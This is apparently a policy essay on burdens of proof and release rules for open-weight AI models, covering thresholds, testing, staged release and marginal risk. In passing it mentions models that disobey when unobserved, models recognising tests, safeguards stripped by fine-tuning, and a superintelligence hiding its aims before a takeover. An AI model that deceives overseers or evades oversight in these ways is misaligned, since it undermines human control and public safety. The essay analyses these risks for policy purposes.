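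They gave some figures purely as illustrations. The limit was 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, and the same for AI-enabled cyberattacks and for AI escaping human control. It was 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

Under the break-even rule, p = B/H, a limit of 1 in 100,000 is right when the harm would be 100,000 times as large as the benefit. Wasil and colleagues do not specify whether the limit applies to a model, a company or a year. If it applied to each release, 100 releases a year at that limit could bring the combined risk to about 1 in 1,000 a year.

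Wasil and colleagues drew on nuclear safety, where a US reactor design must be expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They also cited a limit on the risk of death from reactor accidents. Their footnote explains that this limit is 0.1% of certain other risks Americans already face, not a 0.1% chance of a fatal accident.

Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of core damage by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has comparable data on how often criminals who download a model will manage to cause harm with it. A reactor also stays where it was built and its owner can shut it down, whereas a developer can't recall model weights once others have copied them.

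Wasil and colleagues divided the technical evidence into behavioural evidence from a model's outputs, cognitive evidence from its internal workings, and developmental evidence from its training. They did not discuss publishing weights, but all three kinds become weaker when strangers can modify the model.

Testers gather behavioural evidence by giving a model many inputs and trying to make it misbehave. If a closed model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that is some evidence that it is safe, because users can reach only the version the developer controls. The same refusals are very little evidence for an open model, because users can remove them by fine-tuning. Testers can instead remove the refusals themselves, train the model on dangerous material and measure what it can then do. This could show that a skilled team with a certain budget failed to make the model dangerous, but it could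 not rule out that someone will succeed later with cheaper hardware or a better method.

Wasil and colleagues illustrated cognitive evidence with a hypothetical test in which a developer receives perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of which disobey instructions when they infer that nobody is watching. The developer must identify the deceptive models from their internal workings, using only cases where all the models behave identically. Success would be good evidence that the developer could tell whether its own model was deceptive, but someone else could still train the published copy to behave differently.

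Cognitive evidence would be more useful for open weights if it could show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge rather than merely withholds it. Wasil and colleagues suggested that researchers might learn to identify concepts such as bioweapons inside a model, but in 2024 they knew of no case where such research had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety.

The most ambitious kind of developmental evidence is a mathematical proof that a training method produces a model with certain safe properties. A proof about the published weights would not cover modified copies unless it covered every change someone might make. Records of the training data could support a more modest claim, such as that the developer left out material on making pathogens. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would then have to find that material and train the model on it, which is harder than removing its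 refusals.

Wasil and colleagues also wanted evidence about how a company operates, including whether it can protect its weights from theft and quickly withdraw a dangerous model. A developer that publishes its weights gives up both protections, so its evidence about the model itself would have to be stronger.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommended a wide margin of safety for open-weight models. They would set the limit for a dangerous skill well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway there. They added that some limits should assume no protection from safeguards, because users can bypass or remove nearly all of them. They also warned against approving each open model by comparing it only with earlier ones, since many small increases could add up to a large one.

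A limit on a model's skill is easier to apply than a limit on the probability of catastrophe, because testers can measure skill. But the regulator must still decide how much skill is too much, which depends on a judgment about the probability of harm.

### Whether a clean test is enough

Some developers have promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to take extra precautions if they find any. Miotti (2025) argued in *Taking control*, first released in 2023 with Akash Wasil as co-author, that such policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side. The company may carry on until auditors show that its model is dangerous, so the model counts as safe if they find nothing, even though they might have missed a dangerous capability. Miotti pointed out that reliable auditing would need a complete list of dangerous scenarios and capabilities and an accurate test for each, and that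 nobody has these.

Miotti was writing about the development of AI that could cause human extinction, but the argument also applies to publishing weights. If a developer may publish whenever its tests find no danger, it benefits from weak tests. A developer could fairly reply that when a strong team tries hard to find a danger and fails, that failure is evidence of safety. The disagreement is then about the standard of proof, meaning how hard the testers must try, and how far below the limit the model must score, before a clean result counts.

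Miotti also gave examples of what companies might have to show, including that they can prevent a model from ever generating certain content and that bypassing its safeguards would cost more than a set amount, such as $100,000. An open model whose refusals disappear after a few steps of fine-tuning would fail both tests.

He then conceded that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". This does little to weaken his own position, because he also wanted a worldwide ban on training models above a certain amount of computing power outside a single international institution. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants the precautionary position to allow the release of some capable models, because if nobody knows how to meet the burden of proof, all of them would be withheld by default.

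### The argument from information

A developer knows what data it trained a model on, what its unpublished tests found and how the model behaves without safeguards. Before release, outsiders know little beyond what the developer tells them, so it seems reasonable to ask the developer to produce the evidence. If a developer may release a model unless someone else proves it dangerous, it might also choose not to look for evidence of danger, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of such rules in general. Paskov and colleagues found that testing was sparse, which is consistent with this worry.

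Judge Christopher Weeramantry used the argument from information in a 1995 International Court of Justice case on nuclear testing. New Zealand had earlier sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific, and the court ended that case in 1974 because France had committed to stopping them. New Zealand could return if anything affected the basis of that judgment, and it did so in 1995, when France was testing underground. The court rejected the request by 12 votes to 3, holding that only new atmospheric tests would have affected the 1974 judgment.

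Weeramantry dissented. New Zealand feared that radioactive material would leak from the two atolls where France tested, but it had only indirect evidence. It said France had allowed three limited investigations of one atoll and none of the other, where the larger explosions took place. Weeramantry wrote that environmental law puts the burden on whoever threatens environmental damage to prove that it will not happen, and that this rule was well enough established for the court to apply. But he chose not to rely on it and left the burden on New Zealand. He asked only for a prima facie case (one strong enough to require an answer) and found that New Zealand had made one.

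Weeramantry's opinion supports a two-step rule better than it supports a blanket presumption of danger. On radioactive waste in the sea, he wrote that the burden shifts once a danger appears to be "within the bounds of reasonable possibility". For model weights, critics might first have to present concrete evidence of danger, such as alarming results from a similar model, and the developer would then have to answer with what it knows. Weeramantry also thought France could easily defeat New Zealand's claim if its tests were as safe as it said, because a proper environmental assessment would confirm their safety.

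Trade judges have given precaution less weight. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled on a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. It held that the precautionary principle did not by itself override a treaty rule requiring such bans to be based on a risk assessment. On that reasoning, precaution alone does not shift a burden that a treaty has already assigned.

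*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that precaution has become a general principle of international law and obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. It also quotes a 2006 trade panel's finding that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised such a principle. Even if the paper is right about the law, a state's duty to act does not settle who must prove what when a developer wants to publish a model.

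The argument from information also has a limit that Weeramantry did not face. The developer knows most about the model, but intelligence agencies know more about hostile states, and biologists know more about what stops an amateur from growing a virus. It would therefore make sense for the developer to prove what a modified model can do and for the government to assess what attackers could achieve with it. Some writers on precaution have proposed a similar split, in which opponents of an activity offer some evidence of serious harm and proponents supply information about the activity.

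### Objections to the burden

Critics of precaution often object that nobody can prove a release will never cause harm. Its defenders reply that anyone proposing a release only has to show safety up to a set threshold, just as regulators do not expect a reactor's designer to prove that the core will never melt.

The objection applies again when the threshold is very low. Showing by trial alone, with 95% confidence, that an event happens less than once in 100,000 trials takes about 300,000 trials without the event. No developer can release 300,000 models, so developers would have to calculate the risk from estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them and how many would fail anyway. Most of these estimates would be guesses. Raman and colleagues accept that estimates for rare catastrophes can cover a very broad range. This is a good reason to prefer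 limits on capability to limits on probability such as 1 in 100,000.

A related complaint is that a burden of proof nobody can meet is a ban. Miotti would accept that result for the most powerful systems, but Raman and colleagues think developers might compete to produce the best evidence of safety. That could happen only if developers know what evidence the regulator would accept. If a regulator refuses a release and cannot name any result that would have changed its decision, it has in effect banned the release.

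The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that the strong principle rules out every option, including caution, because regulation and doing nothing both create risks. Withholding a model might leave a hospital without a useful tool or a security team without a way to find flaws. If developers must prove that release is safe, someone should also have to prove that withholding is safe, which is no easier to do.

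Sunstein thought people miss this because they notice only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains and worry more about dangers that come easily to mind. They may think about how terrible an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, or focus on one problem and overlook the side effects of solving it. These habits could bias people against open weights, because what is lost by withholding them is harder to see.

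But Sunstein agreed that even a low risk of disaster can justify regulation, much as it can justify buying insurance. His objection is strongest against a rule that covers every kind of harm. A rule that covers only catastrophes can require withholding weights without also forbidding it, as long as withholding them could not itself lead to a catastrophe. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires this consistency in his account, where a version of the principle can justify a precaution only if it does not also recommend against that precaution.

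A precautionary approach can also account for the benefits lost by withholding a model. Under the minimax regret rule, people choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option proves than the alternative. If release brings a benefit of 10 and a dangerous model also causes a harm of 1,000, releasing a dangerous model is 990 worse than withholding it, while withholding a harmless one is 10 worse than releasing it. The rule therefore favours withholding, but it would favour release if the benefit were more than half the harm.

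Sunstein's objection is strongest when releasing the weights and withholding them could both end in disaster. Suppose a hostile state already had a powerful hacking model, and power grid operators could defend themselves only with an equally powerful open model. The precautionary principle would then favor neither choice, and the people deciding would still have to estimate the probabilities.

### What evidence would be enough

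Supporters of the precautionary position do not all ask for the same thing. Mark and Scher look to the government for assurance, while Wasil and colleagues look to the developer for proof. Adapted to open weights, with the margins that Raman and colleagues recommend, the evidence for release might include:

- limits for each serious danger, which someone other than the developer set before testing began
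- results from testers who removed the safeguards and fine-tuned the model, showing that it stayed well below those limits
- an explanation of why the model lacks the dangerous skill, such as records of what the developer left out of its training
- a frank account of what the testers could not check.

Raman and colleagues also think that a duty to show safety could encourage developers to release models in phases, which would give regulators more evidence before the final step.

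The developer of a small model could probably supply all of this, because a model far below expert skill leaves a lot of room for error. Probably nobody could now do so for an open model near the frontier, because models increasingly recognise tests and nobody can try every modification that users might make. A limit of 1 in 100,000 on the probability of catastrophe looks unachievable for any capable model.

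Developers and governments have produced some of the evidence. But OpenAI approved GPT-OSS partly because it trailed the company's closed models, and the British and American finding on Kimi K3's hacking ability was also relative to rival models. Neither comparison shows that the risk was below a fixed limit.

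## Rules in between: test first, release in stages, or wait for warning signs

Often nobody can show either that publishing a capable model's weights would do serious harm or that the risk is below a fixed limit. Some people therefore want to gather more evidence before the final decision, by having the developer test the model first, release it in stages, or publish it while the government watches for warning signs. These rules still need a default, because the weights are either public or closed while the evidence comes in, and the testing or waiting may not settle the question.

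### Test first

In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with part of the industry letter. He wrote that whether open models add to the risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment risks come from a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.) He also welcomed industry proposals to fully exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

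Under this rule, a developer may publish a weak model without proving anything, but must keep the weights of a strong one closed until the tests are finished. Amodei does not say how to separate weak models from strong ones, who would run the tests or which results would stop a release. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, called the statement ambiguous. He noted that Anthropic supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If tests confirm that, a rule against publishing dangerous models might soon block most new open models near the frontier.

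A developer might be able to remove a model's dangerous abilities and keep the rest. Amodei points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training. Tse and colleagues describe work that tries to separate selected abilities into modules during training, so that the developer can withhold those modules at release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale. Thinking Machines, which publishes weights itself, reports in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it is studying whether dangerous abilities can exist apart from general intelligence. If such methods worked, a developer whose model did badly on a test could fix the problem and try again.

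Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks it might, because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. Without that cooperation, people everywhere could download an untested foreign model while competing models were still being tested.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a narrower trigger. They called for thorough tests and an independent evaluation of any model suspected of being able to create weapons of mass destruction. They suggested that an international agreement should prohibit releasing the weights of any model found to be as capable as an expert virologist.

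Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify whose suspicion should trigger testing, or on what grounds. A developer that never checks what its model knows about viruses has less reason to suspect a danger. Amodei's trigger is general capability, so a developer cannot avoid it by not checking for specific dangers. But it also makes developers pay to test capable models that nobody has any particular reason to fear.

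Hendrycks and colleagues are more specific about what evidence would count. One of their measures tests whether amateurs in a controlled setting can make a powerful biological or cyber weapon. If a model makes this possible, they see keeping its weights closed as a way to give governments time to strengthen critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. After that, the same test result might justify a different decision.

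They prefer liability to licensing, because safety practices change too fast for most government agencies to keep up. The law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its system to cause great harm. Without a licensing requirement, no official would have to approve a release, so after an inconclusive test the developer would apparently decide for itself whether to release the model and risk a lawsuit. Liability is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, since no developer could pay for the damage done by a pandemic.

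### What a test is worth

Suppose again that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10, but there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous and its release would cause a harm of 1,000. Releasing it now is worth 10 − 20 = −10, and withholding it is worth 0. Now suppose that a test costs 1, catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and never flags a safe one. The developer publishes the weights if the test finds nothing.

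The test catches the danger in 1.6% of cases (80% of 2%) and misses it in 0.4%. The developer therefore publishes in 98.4% of cases, for an average benefit of 9.84. The harm from missed dangers averages 4, and the test itself subtracts another 1. Testing first is therefore worth 9.84 − 4 − 1 = 4.84, much better than either alternative.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Withhold | Test, then release if clean | Best choice |
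|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 0 | 8.8 | Release now |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | Test first |
| 2% | −10 | 0 | 4.8 | Test first |
| 5% | −40 | 0 | −1.4 | Withhold |

Testing first is the best choice when the chance of danger is between about 0.13% and 4.3%. Below that range, the benefit of testing is too small to justify it, which supports exempting weak models. Above it, a clean result lowers the chance of danger too little to justify the test. A model with a 5% chance of being dangerous before the test still has about a 1.04% chance after a clean result, slightly above the break-even probability of 1%.

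The answer also depends on how good the test is. At a 2% chance of danger, the test must catch at least 56% of dangerous models for testing first to beat withholding. False alarms matter less in this example. If the test wrongly flagged a tenth of the safe models, testing first would still be worth about 3.9. A test is useful only if its result can change the decision, so a developer that would publish whatever the testers found would lose 1 by testing and gain nothing.

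### When the test settles nothing

Real tests can end without a clear answer. A model may score close to the limit, or show signs that it recognised the test. If that result is equally likely for a safe model and a dangerous one, the estimate of danger does not change. In the earlier example, where informed people's estimates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, those who started at 0.1% would still publish and those who started at 5% would still withhold.

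The two camps might still disagree after a clean result. With the test described above, a clean result would lower the estimate of 0.1% to 0.02% and the estimate of 5% to 1.04%, which are still on opposite sides of the break-even point. The camps may also disagree about whether the test catches 80% of dangerous models, in which case the same result would change their estimates by different amounts.

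A law that requires tests must therefore also specify what happens afterwards. If the developer may publish unless the test finds danger, the law is a presumption of openness with a compulsory test added. If the developer may publish only when the test shows that the risk is low, the law is the precautionary position. Amodei's statement is compatible with both, so two governments could adopt his rule and treat the same model in opposite ways when the test shows neither danger nor low risk. They could order another test, but a government that keeps ordering tests without limit has in practice chosen to withhold the model.

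### Green, yellow and red zones

A rule with several tiers allows outcomes between full release and none. Tse and colleagues propose a framework in which a developer considers where people will run a model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. The model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can withstand. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in two years if, for instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA start screening their orders by then.

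The developer would judge a model's capabilities by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from its weights. Publishing a model makes it available to everyone at once, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to teams with as much money and skill as the developer. Tse and colleagues would therefore set lower limits for open models than for closed ones.

A model is in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model as released and for modified versions that others may make. The developer then publishes the weights in full. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take precautions. The developer might share the model with vetted researchers, or offer it through an API while considering whether to publish the weights. A model is in the red zone if it crosses a set limit for a danger such as cyberattacks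 or biological weapons. The developer then suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

The default in the red zone is to withhold a model, but a model enters that zone only if an evaluation shows that it has crossed a red line. An inconclusive evaluation would show neither that nor that the risk is broadly acceptable, so the model would most naturally fall in the yellow zone, though Tse and colleagues do not say so outright. They ask developers to report how uncertain their risk estimates are and to account for this in later decisions. On this reading, the default for doubtful cases is restricted access. A developer that wants full release must show that the risk is acceptable, and anyone who wants to suspend the release must show that the model has crossed a red line.

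Evidence about how the developer trained the model could help move it from yellow to green. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models resisted malicious fine-tuning far better if their developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data than if they had patched the models afterwards. Filtering is an incomplete defence because a user can still supply the missing information while running the model. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever they materially change the training data, the model's design, its access to tools or the method of release.

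The framework is voluntary, and developers classify their own models. Tse and colleagues recommend an outside audit for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, and lighter checks for one well behind them. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, hosting sites and others would have to limit the damage.

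For loss of human control, Tse and colleagues instead place the burden of proof on the people who fear it. They leave it out of their list of risks that open release makes worse because they found no substantial evidence that it belongs there, but they would add it if such evidence appeared.

### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, places the burden of proof on developers more plainly in *Beyond the Binary*. Developers could release a model only as openly as they had shown to be safe. Most systems could remain fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank, a large medical database, admits only approved users. Others could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights.

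At the top tier, the developer must not release a model that it cannot release safely. The Centre would open models only when there is credible evidence that someone can control the risks, so a frontier model that looks dangerous would stay closed if tests were inconclusive. The Centre accepts that some future models may be too capable to open safely at any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

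The Centre sets no numerical limits for its tiers. It wants public AI safety institutes to develop them with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. One reason is that developers' own limits differ so much. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek then outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. General benchmarks are a poor measure of skill with pathogens, so the DeepSeek model may have been less dangerous, but without common tiers DeepSeek was not required to check.

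Better technology could change the Centre's answer for a particular model. The Centre hopes that better ways of tracing copies and marking their outputs will eventually let developers release more capable models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article by the Centre's authors in Transformer, restates the proposal and says evaluators should ask which additional safeguards, if any, would make an unsafe release safe.

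Sharing weights with verified researchers is riskier than offering an API, because any of them might leak a copy. If each of 500 researchers independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 39%. A developer that is unsure about a model can withdraw API access, but it may be unable to recall weights that researchers have downloaded, and a leak is as permanent as publication.

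### Weights last

Other rules put the steps of a release in a fixed order. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested that a developer first publish research papers and the general design, then offer an API, and release the weights once people understand the model's safety better. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that publishing the weights permanently ends a developer's control over the model, which is the argument for releasing them last.

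OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, at first withholding the full version because it feared misuse. Mira Murati worked at OpenAI at the time, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Her company, Thinking Machines, now publishes weights and includes staged releases among its safety measures.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley turned this order into a general rule in the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. The rule covers any model near, at or above the frontier whose developer plans to publish the weights. The developer should first offer the model in a closed or restricted form. It should publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period and it is sufficiently confident in how it manages the risks. Models above the frontier should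 get the longest and most thorough evaluation. If the trial period is inconclusive, the weights stay closed by default.

Whether a developer must release a model in stages depends on what counts as the frontier. The Berkeley researchers say that a developer of open models may reasonably compare its model with other open ones. On that comparison, the leading open model is always at the frontier, even if closed models are months ahead, so its developer must go through the stages. OpenAI's argument that GPT-OSS trailed its closed models would not have excused the company from doing so.

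Releasing a model in stages may prove little, as the researchers' own example shows. Elon Musk's company xAI offered its Grok-1 model to users before it published the weights, which is the right order. But the researchers did not know what safety tests xAI had run, and outsiders could not tell whether anyone had learned anything between the two stages.

A trial period is a kind of test, so the earlier arithmetic applies. If the chance of danger is 2% and the loss from delay is 1, the trial must reveal a real danger at least 56% of the time to be worth more than keeping the weights closed for good. A period of hosted access may well fall short, because its users get the model with its safeguards in place, while the main danger of publication comes from people who remove them. The developer would therefore also need to test a modified version.

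The Berkeley researchers let the developer define what period and what level of confidence are sufficient. Commey proposes a release memorandum that would make such terms more concrete. In it, the developer would specify the period the decision covers and the kinds of people it affects, and estimate how likely each group is to have access with and without the release. The developer would also give evidence for its estimates of the benefit or harm from that access, and define what would reopen the decision. For example, a developer might write that it will publish after six months unless testers with a fixed budget can get a modified version to exceed a fixed score. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had followed its own rule.

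### Publish, watch and be ready to act

A government can also let developers publish now and prepare to restrict them later. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered a study of open weights. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and published its findings in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

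Developers could therefore go on publishing. In the meantime, NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence by supporting research and encouraging audits and disclosures, or compelling them if appropriate. Officials would evaluate the evidence by developing risk indicators and thresholds and measuring how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. If the risks grew, the government could restrict access to models or take other measures.

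As under a presumption of openness, the weights stay available if the evidence is inconclusive, and the government must justify any restrictions. But NTIA also gave the government a duty to look for that evidence, which partly answers the complaint by Casper and colleagues that people use demands for proof to delay action.

NTIA acknowledged that, under its approach, evidence that justified restricting a model might appear only after the developer had built or released it, unless research and monitoring improved. Better monitoring would help only if it gave the government enough time to respond.

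The gap between closed and open models gives some idea of how long that is. In June 2026 Andrew Strait, a senior official at the AI Security Institute, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. If a closed model is the first to show a dangerous ability, the government has roughly that long before an open model catches up. NTIA's study took about nine months from the president's order to publication, so a government that began a similar study when the closed model appeared would probably not finish before the open one arrived.

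The rule also needs thresholds, which NTIA left for later work. Unless they are set in advance, officials could measure the gap exactly and still not know whether it was short enough to act on. A six-month gap might be long enough to repair important software but much too short to prepare for a new pathogen. Commey suggests that a regulator also gather evidence on past incidents, on whether people can get a substitute abroad, and on whether it could enforce a rule across borders. A dangerous ability that no foreign model had would then be a stronger reason to act than one that anyone could already download.

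### React after the first serious harm

In Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, Alexander argued for waiting until the first serious harm. He is neutral about open weights and would not campaign for a ban now, but he suspects that a disaster will lead governments to ban them before long.

Alexander's reasons are mostly political. He thinks people resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then demand drastic measures once one has begun. His examples are the attacks of September 11, Covid and the break-in at Hugging Face. He also thinks the supporters of open weights are powerful and sure they are right, so people who worry about AI would use up all their influence in a fight they would lose. He wants them to save that influence for dangers where the first clear warning would come too late.

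Alexander does not count hacking among those dangers. He thinks criminals with open models might do billions of dollars' worth of damage, but that the government would step in long before the internet collapsed. He reasons similarly about bioterrorism. The median number of deaths in attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list of such incidents is zero. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not scale up. He argues that AI will make these attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he expects that an AI-assisted anthrax campaign that killed two people would be enough to bring about a ban.

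He makes an exception for an AI takeover. A superintelligent system that wanted to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, so there might be no small first attack to serve as a warning. The research needed to prevent a takeover could also take years. So he wants people to act on that danger in advance, but he doesn't consider it a strong argument against open weights. Closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, and if their developers had learned to control them, those closed models could help people prepare for dangerous open ones.

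Alexander thinks the best counterargument to his own position is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that AI may go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand without anyone attempting an attack in between. The first attack that used AI could then be catastrophic. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone will get people's attention.

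The strength of the first reply depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose people attempt such attacks once every two years on average, at random times, and AI takes one year to go from doubling the attacks' effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance that nobody attempts an attack during that year is about 61%. If AI also doubles the frequency of attempts, the chance is still about 37%. An attempt would also serve as a warning only if investigators discovered that the attacker had used an open model, and no company would have a record of the conversations.

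The reply about hacking assumes that one kind of harm will alert people to another. The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence for this assumption. It happened in July, yet the White House framework completed in August placed no restrictions on open models after their release. But the models involved were closed and nobody died, so a damaging attack with an open model might well produce a stronger reaction.

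Alexander also assumes that the danger grows gradually from one release to the next. If it does, a ban after the first deaths would stop the much more dangerous models still to come, and the models already public would be only a little more dangerous than those before them. Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason to doubt this assumption. People can keep improving a model after its release, well beyond what testers saw, so a model that seemed to offer attackers little help might later offer them a great deal.

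The political argument applies to campaigners but not to developers. A company that thinks its own model could help a terrorist can keep the weights closed without persuading voters or defeating a lobby. To justify publishing them, it would need to rely on Alexander's other reason for patience, that open weights might let people own the AI they depend on instead of renting it from a few companies.

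Alexander would probably accept restrictions after the first deaths or very large losses from an attack with an open model. By his own reasoning, he should accept them earlier if there were good evidence that a particular harm would come without a smaller one first. For bioterrorism, that evidence might come from repeated trials in which amateurs failed to make a dangerous pathogen with one generation of models but succeeded with the next.

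## Measuring the danger before release: added risk and worst-case tests

Most of these rules require someone to prove, before the weights are public, that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Both sides therefore need to estimate how much a release would add to the existing danger and what a skilled attacker could make the model do.

### Marginal risk in six steps

By early 2024, researchers had found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the same information was already on the internet, so the finding did not show that the models made an attack any likelier. They adapted a method from computer security for working out marginal risk, which has six steps:

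1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much risk of this harm there is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps by using AI themselves.
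6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two threats, one of which was the use of AI to find security flaws in software. They judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. A company that runs a closed model also struggles to spot this kind of misuse, because criminals and security engineers make similar requests.

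The other threat was fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop and face-swapping programs had existed for years, but users could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a laptop and easily get around its safeguards. There were already victims, and the paper describes the marginal risk as considerable.

Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that AI progress would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption looks much weaker now that AI models have broken into real companies' servers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. But because they stated it, readers can see why the conclusion may no longer hold.

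Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined had not fully completed these steps, though they added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. How much these gaps in the evidence matter for a release depends on the default rule. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, an earlier article on the same project, concluded that without evidence of such risks, policymakers should be cautious about policies that curb the benefits of open models. A supporter of precaution could treat the same gaps as a reason to wait.

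Kapoor and colleagues also accept that their method cannot settle whether to release a model. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Added to what?

The size of the added risk depends on the baseline, meaning what the new model is compared with. Suppose researchers ask amateurs to complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen, and 14% of those with the new open model succeed. The table gives invented success rates for amateurs who have something else instead.

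| What people have instead | Success rate | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 5% | 9 points |
| A closed model with safeguards | 7% | 7 points |
| The best existing open model | 12% | 2 points |
| The same closed model without safeguards | 16% | Nothing |

Each comparison measures something different. Comparing the new model with a search engine shows how far AI in general has changed the danger, but it attributes to the new model help that older models already give. Comparing it with the existing open model shows what this release would change today. Comparing it with a closed model with safeguards shows what publishing the weights would add to selling access through an API. An unguarded closed model is a sensible baseline only if attackers can reliably get past the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards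 also fail, so the fairest estimate of added risk probably lies between the results from the two closed baselines.

The gap between those two baselines may be growing. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards makes a bigger difference to dangerous abilities in larger models.

The baseline also determines how hard the burden of proof is to meet. A trial needs about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 14% at the usual 5% significance level, but about 4,400 in each to detect a rise from 12% to 14%. Critics who must prove that a model is more dangerous than the best existing open one would therefore almost never succeed. A developer who only has to report "no significant difference" could run a small trial and almost always pass. To get real evidence of safety, a regulator would have to ask the developer to show that any increase was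 below a set size, which also takes a large trial.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies already referred to comparisons with competitors in their safety policies, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its own safeguards if another developer released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

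Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can apply such a rule accurately, because it would have to know how capable a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. This is less of a problem when the rival's weights are public and anyone can test them. Williams and colleagues also remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

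The online essay *marginal risk is bs* objects to the whole idea, calling it another excuse to keep building dangerous AI. It gives the example of a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If ten such laboratories already exist and their accidents are independent, an eleventh raises the monthly risk of a pandemic from about 9.6% to 10.5%. The other laboratories' carelessness barely reduces the risk the new one adds, so it does almost nothing to excuse the new one.

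Deliberate misuse of published weights is different, because an attacker needs only one good model. If a suitable one is already public, releasing another that is no better adds much less danger. But Williams and colleagues point out that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, and that two models with different strengths can be more dangerous together than either alone. An existing model therefore justifies releasing a new one only to the extent that people could do the same harm without the new one.

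### Small additions that compound

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in total risk. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the risk by no more than 5% above its current level. Ten successive releases that each raise it by 5% would all be allowed, but together they would raise the total risk by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), and fifteen would more than double it.

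The regulator might not notice a small increase in dangerous skills from one release to the next, because test scores for these skills can have margins of error several points wide. A developer could honestly report no clear increase every time.

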